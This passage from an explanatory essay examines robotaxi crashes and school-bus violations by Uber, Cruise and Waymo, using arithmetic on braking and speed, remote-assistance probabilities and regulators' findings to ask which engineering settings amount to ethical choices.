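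Uber's later changes suggest that the trade-off was less severe than its rules implied. It removed the one-second wait, let the car brake even when it could only soften a collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency brake could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

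The ban on braking to soften a collision is the harder of the two rules to defend. The risk of a false alarm is a reason to wait until the hazard is confirmed, but not a reason to avoid braking hard after that. Davnall's figures show that pedestrians are less likely to die in slower impacts.

### San Francisco: stay put or clear the road

The San Francisco crash involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing Fifth Street at Market Street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 m and reaching nearly 8 mph before it stopped again. The woman survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

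The car had as little opportunity to choose before the first impact as the Waymo in Dallas, because another driver had knocked a person into its path. Once it had stopped, it had time, and staying there would have prevented the dragging, so it did not face a forced choice at that point.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department had complained about driverless cars getting in its way. The Waymo that spun round on the freeway in Scottsdale shows why a car sometimes needs to move. But if someone is under the car, even a slight movement can kill them.

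Whether the car should move depends on how likely it is that someone is underneath. Suppose, for illustration, that staying in the lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to another serious injury, while driving off with someone underneath has a 90% chance of causing one. Moving is then safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is below about 1 in 900. Software that has just registered a collision with a pedestrian could hardly estimate the chance to be that low unless its sensors detected her somewhere else. On a fast road, another vehicle is much more likely to hit the stopped car, so the threshold would be higher.

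Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and had lost track of the woman. One of the car's cameras captured her feet and lower legs, but the software did not recognise them as a person's. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

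Cruise recalled its 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. A human driver can get out and look under the car, but a driverless car needs sensors that cover the space beneath it or a remote worker who can look through its cameras. Without either, the safest default on a city street is probably to stay put after any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist until a person has checked. This also fits the earlier survey in which nearly all respondents wanted a self-driving car to stop at the scene.

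The inquiries also examined what Cruise told the authorities. California's DMV suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that managers knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. They had planned to show officials a video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection may have kept some of them from seeing all of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that managers had intended to deceive them.

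Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate settlement with federal prosecutors it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. The omission points to a serious problem for anyone who searches company crash reports for ethical choices, because Cruise left out the part of the crash in which its car had a real alternative while describing the part in which the car could do very little.

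### Santa Monica: quick reactions and careful speed

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger at the school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the fifth of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 m before the crash site.

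Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. At the same idealised deceleration of 7 m/s² as before, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes about 3.6 m and stopping completely takes 4.1 m, so the car needed about another half a metre to stop.

Swerving would not have helped, because a car at 17 mph needs more distance to swerve than to stop, and there were other vehicles to its left. Nobody was on board and there was no sign that anyone else was in danger, so the car did not have to choose between victims at the last moment.

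A slightly lower speed would have made a large difference. If the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had reacted just as quickly, the highest speed from which it could have stopped is

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

This result doesn't depend on how strong the brakes are, as long as they slow the car evenly. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the car would have stopped in time. The girl had also already crossed most of the car's width when it hit her near its right headlight, so she might have got clear if the car had arrived even slightly later.

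Waymo says its model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes only 1.3 m, so the modelled driver began braking about 2.3 m later than the Waymo car, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. That difference in reaction time is believable, and it matters because a child could be hurt much more badly at 14 mph than at 6 mph.

A careful human might have been driving slower than 17 mph. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that Waymo's model covers only what happens after the child comes into view and ignores whether the driver should already have been more cautious. NHTSA had described other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks a child running out in those conditions is an ordinary event that drivers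 should expect. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports his point that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have better safety records.

The same arithmetic shows how much caution could make up for slow reactions:

| Driver | Speed beforehand | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The Waymo, by the company's account | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, by Waymo's model | 17 mph | About 14 mph |
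| The Waymo, if it had been slower | 15 mph | No impact |
| Attentive human, if slower | 12 mph | No impact |

The last row assumes that the human takes at least half a second to react and brakes 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo would. Under those assumptions, driving 5 mph slower would have helped more than the Waymo's quicker reactions. A driver can be both cautious and quick, and a machine that slowed to 12 mph near schools would be safer than either the human or the Waymo in this comparison.

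Koopman is less fair when he contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives at the speed limit and ignores its surroundings. The Waymo was travelling 8 mph below the limit, though that does not prove it was being cautious. It had just turned out of a junction with a stop sign and may still have been accelerating towards 25 mph. It could have obeyed the 15 mph limit and still reached 17 mph by the time it braked, with only gentle acceleration. A record of its speed over the previous ten seconds, and of its software's target speed, would settle whether it was being cautious.

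Wessling (2026) notes in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* that Waymo's claim about human drivers was difficult to verify because the company had not released video of the crash when it made the claim. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share the video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the car's cameras had captured a door opening in the queue, the software could have had reason to slow down earlier.

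The crash report Waymo filed is much less informative. In the copy published as Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), the written account mentions a pedestrian who came out from behind an SUV, hard braking and minor injuries, but not a school or a child. The only speed given is 6 mph. Someone reading it without the investigators' documents would have little reason to ask whether the car should have been driving more slowly.

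Choosing how slowly a car should pass a school means weighing risk against delay. At 12 mph instead of 17, driving 200 m takes about 11 seconds longer. That delay seems minor when children are getting out of cars, and an empty car has no passenger to inconvenience. Intel proposed that cars should slow down wherever their view is blocked, which would lead to a similar speed if a child might appear 5 m ahead. On a wide road at midnight, driving that slowly would cause delay for almost no benefit, so engineers have to decide which signs of danger should make the car slow down.

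Both federal inquiries concern those earlier decisions. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation on 28 January, examines whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. The car stayed where it was until a remote worker in Michigan, who had called 911, directed it to the kerb. This was a much better response than Cruise's. The NTSB still listed its investigation as ongoing in April 2026, and neither agency appears to have published findings since.

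### School buses: stopping and then driving on

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo that did not stop. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus close to children getting off, and drove away along the other side of the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

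The Austin school district in Texas later documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Wessling reported that the district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus pickup and drop-off times.

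In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software fault that could make them drive past a bus after slowing or stopping for it. Waymo said it had finished installing the new software on the cars on 17 November, so the recall required no further work on them.

Eight weeks after that date, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next:

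1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Four other vehicles drove past the bus.
4. The assistant answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

The Waymo correctly stayed still until a person gave it the wrong answer. Nobody was hurt. Staying still would have harmed nobody either, and Texas law required it, so this was not a dilemma.

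Remote assistance is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. A car that stopped indefinitely whenever its software was uncertain would block roads, and a person can often recognise an unusual scene at a glance. But the company has to decide how much evidence is needed before the car moves. Suppose the software had calculated a 95% probability that the car was facing a bus with its signals on, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly one time in 50. After one assistant answered "No", there would still be a 28% chance that the signals were on. If a second assistant independently gave the same answer, the chance would fall below 1%. Asking twice would probably only add some delay, whereas driving on could kill a child. The published account does not include the probability calculated by the Waymo's software, or whether the software still used it after the assistant answered.

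In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant could decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also asked how many times Waymo's cars had encountered one, a number needed to compare them with human drivers. Waymo has said it is confident that its record around school buses is better than human drivers', while Koopman replies that, based on the available data, it may be about ten times worse. Humans also broke this law in the Austin incident, where the Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus.

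On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

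Most of the incidents happened after the update, so the new software did not solve the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three school months before the update and 30 in the nine months after. Most would have come later, even though the monthly rate had halved. The number of cars and buses on the road also matters. NHTSA has not published its total, so outsiders cannot do the calculation. A lack of citations is also weak evidence, because a car can pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

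Waymo's clearest ethical decision here was to keep driving near school buses while it worked on the fault. By December it had known for months that its cars sometimes drove past loading buses. It could have kept its cars away from bus routes at certain hours, as the Austin district wanted, though it would have provided fewer rides. Continuing benefited Waymo and its passengers but put mainly schoolchildren at risk. If Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers overall, withdrawing them might have exposed other people to more danger, but the company would have needed to show that this danger outweighed the risk at bus stops.

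### Whether an engineering failure can be an ethical decision

An engineer could object that none of these cases involved an ethical choice. Uber's software misclassified a pedestrian, Cruise's misclassified an impact, and a remote worker misread a picture. Nobody decided that one person's life was worth less than another's. If every badly chosen setting counts as an ethical decision, then so does choosing the thickness of a brake pad, and the term becomes too broad to be useful.

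The objection is right about some of the faults. Keeping a record of a person's earlier positions makes the software better at predicting where they will go and puts nobody else in greater danger. Uber's failure to do so was a design error, and repairing it required no judgement about whose safety matters more. Other settings are different because changing them makes some people safer and exposes others to more risk, delay or expense:

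| Case | Mistake in design or judgement | Decision about who bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Discarding the woman's earlier positions | How long to delay braking to avoid false alarms |
| San Francisco | Classifying a frontal impact as a side impact | Whether to move when someone might be under the car |
| Santa Monica | None established | How slowly to drive past a school |
| Austin | Answering "No" about an active school bus | How certain to be before driving on, and whether to operate near buses at all |

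Engineers who knew exactly how often their software raised false alarms would still have to decide how many unnecessary stops to accept in order to avoid missing one pedestrian.

A more difficult objection is that nobody may have made these decisions. Perhaps no one at Cruise ever asked what would happen if the car pulled over with a person underneath, in which case it would be odd to say that the company chose to accept that risk. But people are also responsible for dangers they should have foreseen. Most people would call it a moral failing to speed past a school, even if the driver never thought about the children. The legal term is negligence, and Koopman argues that software companies should answer to a similar standard.

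How far that standard applies to each company depends on what it could have known. Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to watch for such people, yet it had not programmed the software to expect them. Waymo certainly knew about school buses by the time of its recall. The case against Cruise is weaker for the crash itself, which began with an unusual sequence of events, but Cruise could have foreseen that a person might be trapped under a car after a collision.

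Criminal law has so far been easier to apply to the person in the car than to the company that developed it. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber over the Tempe crash. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.
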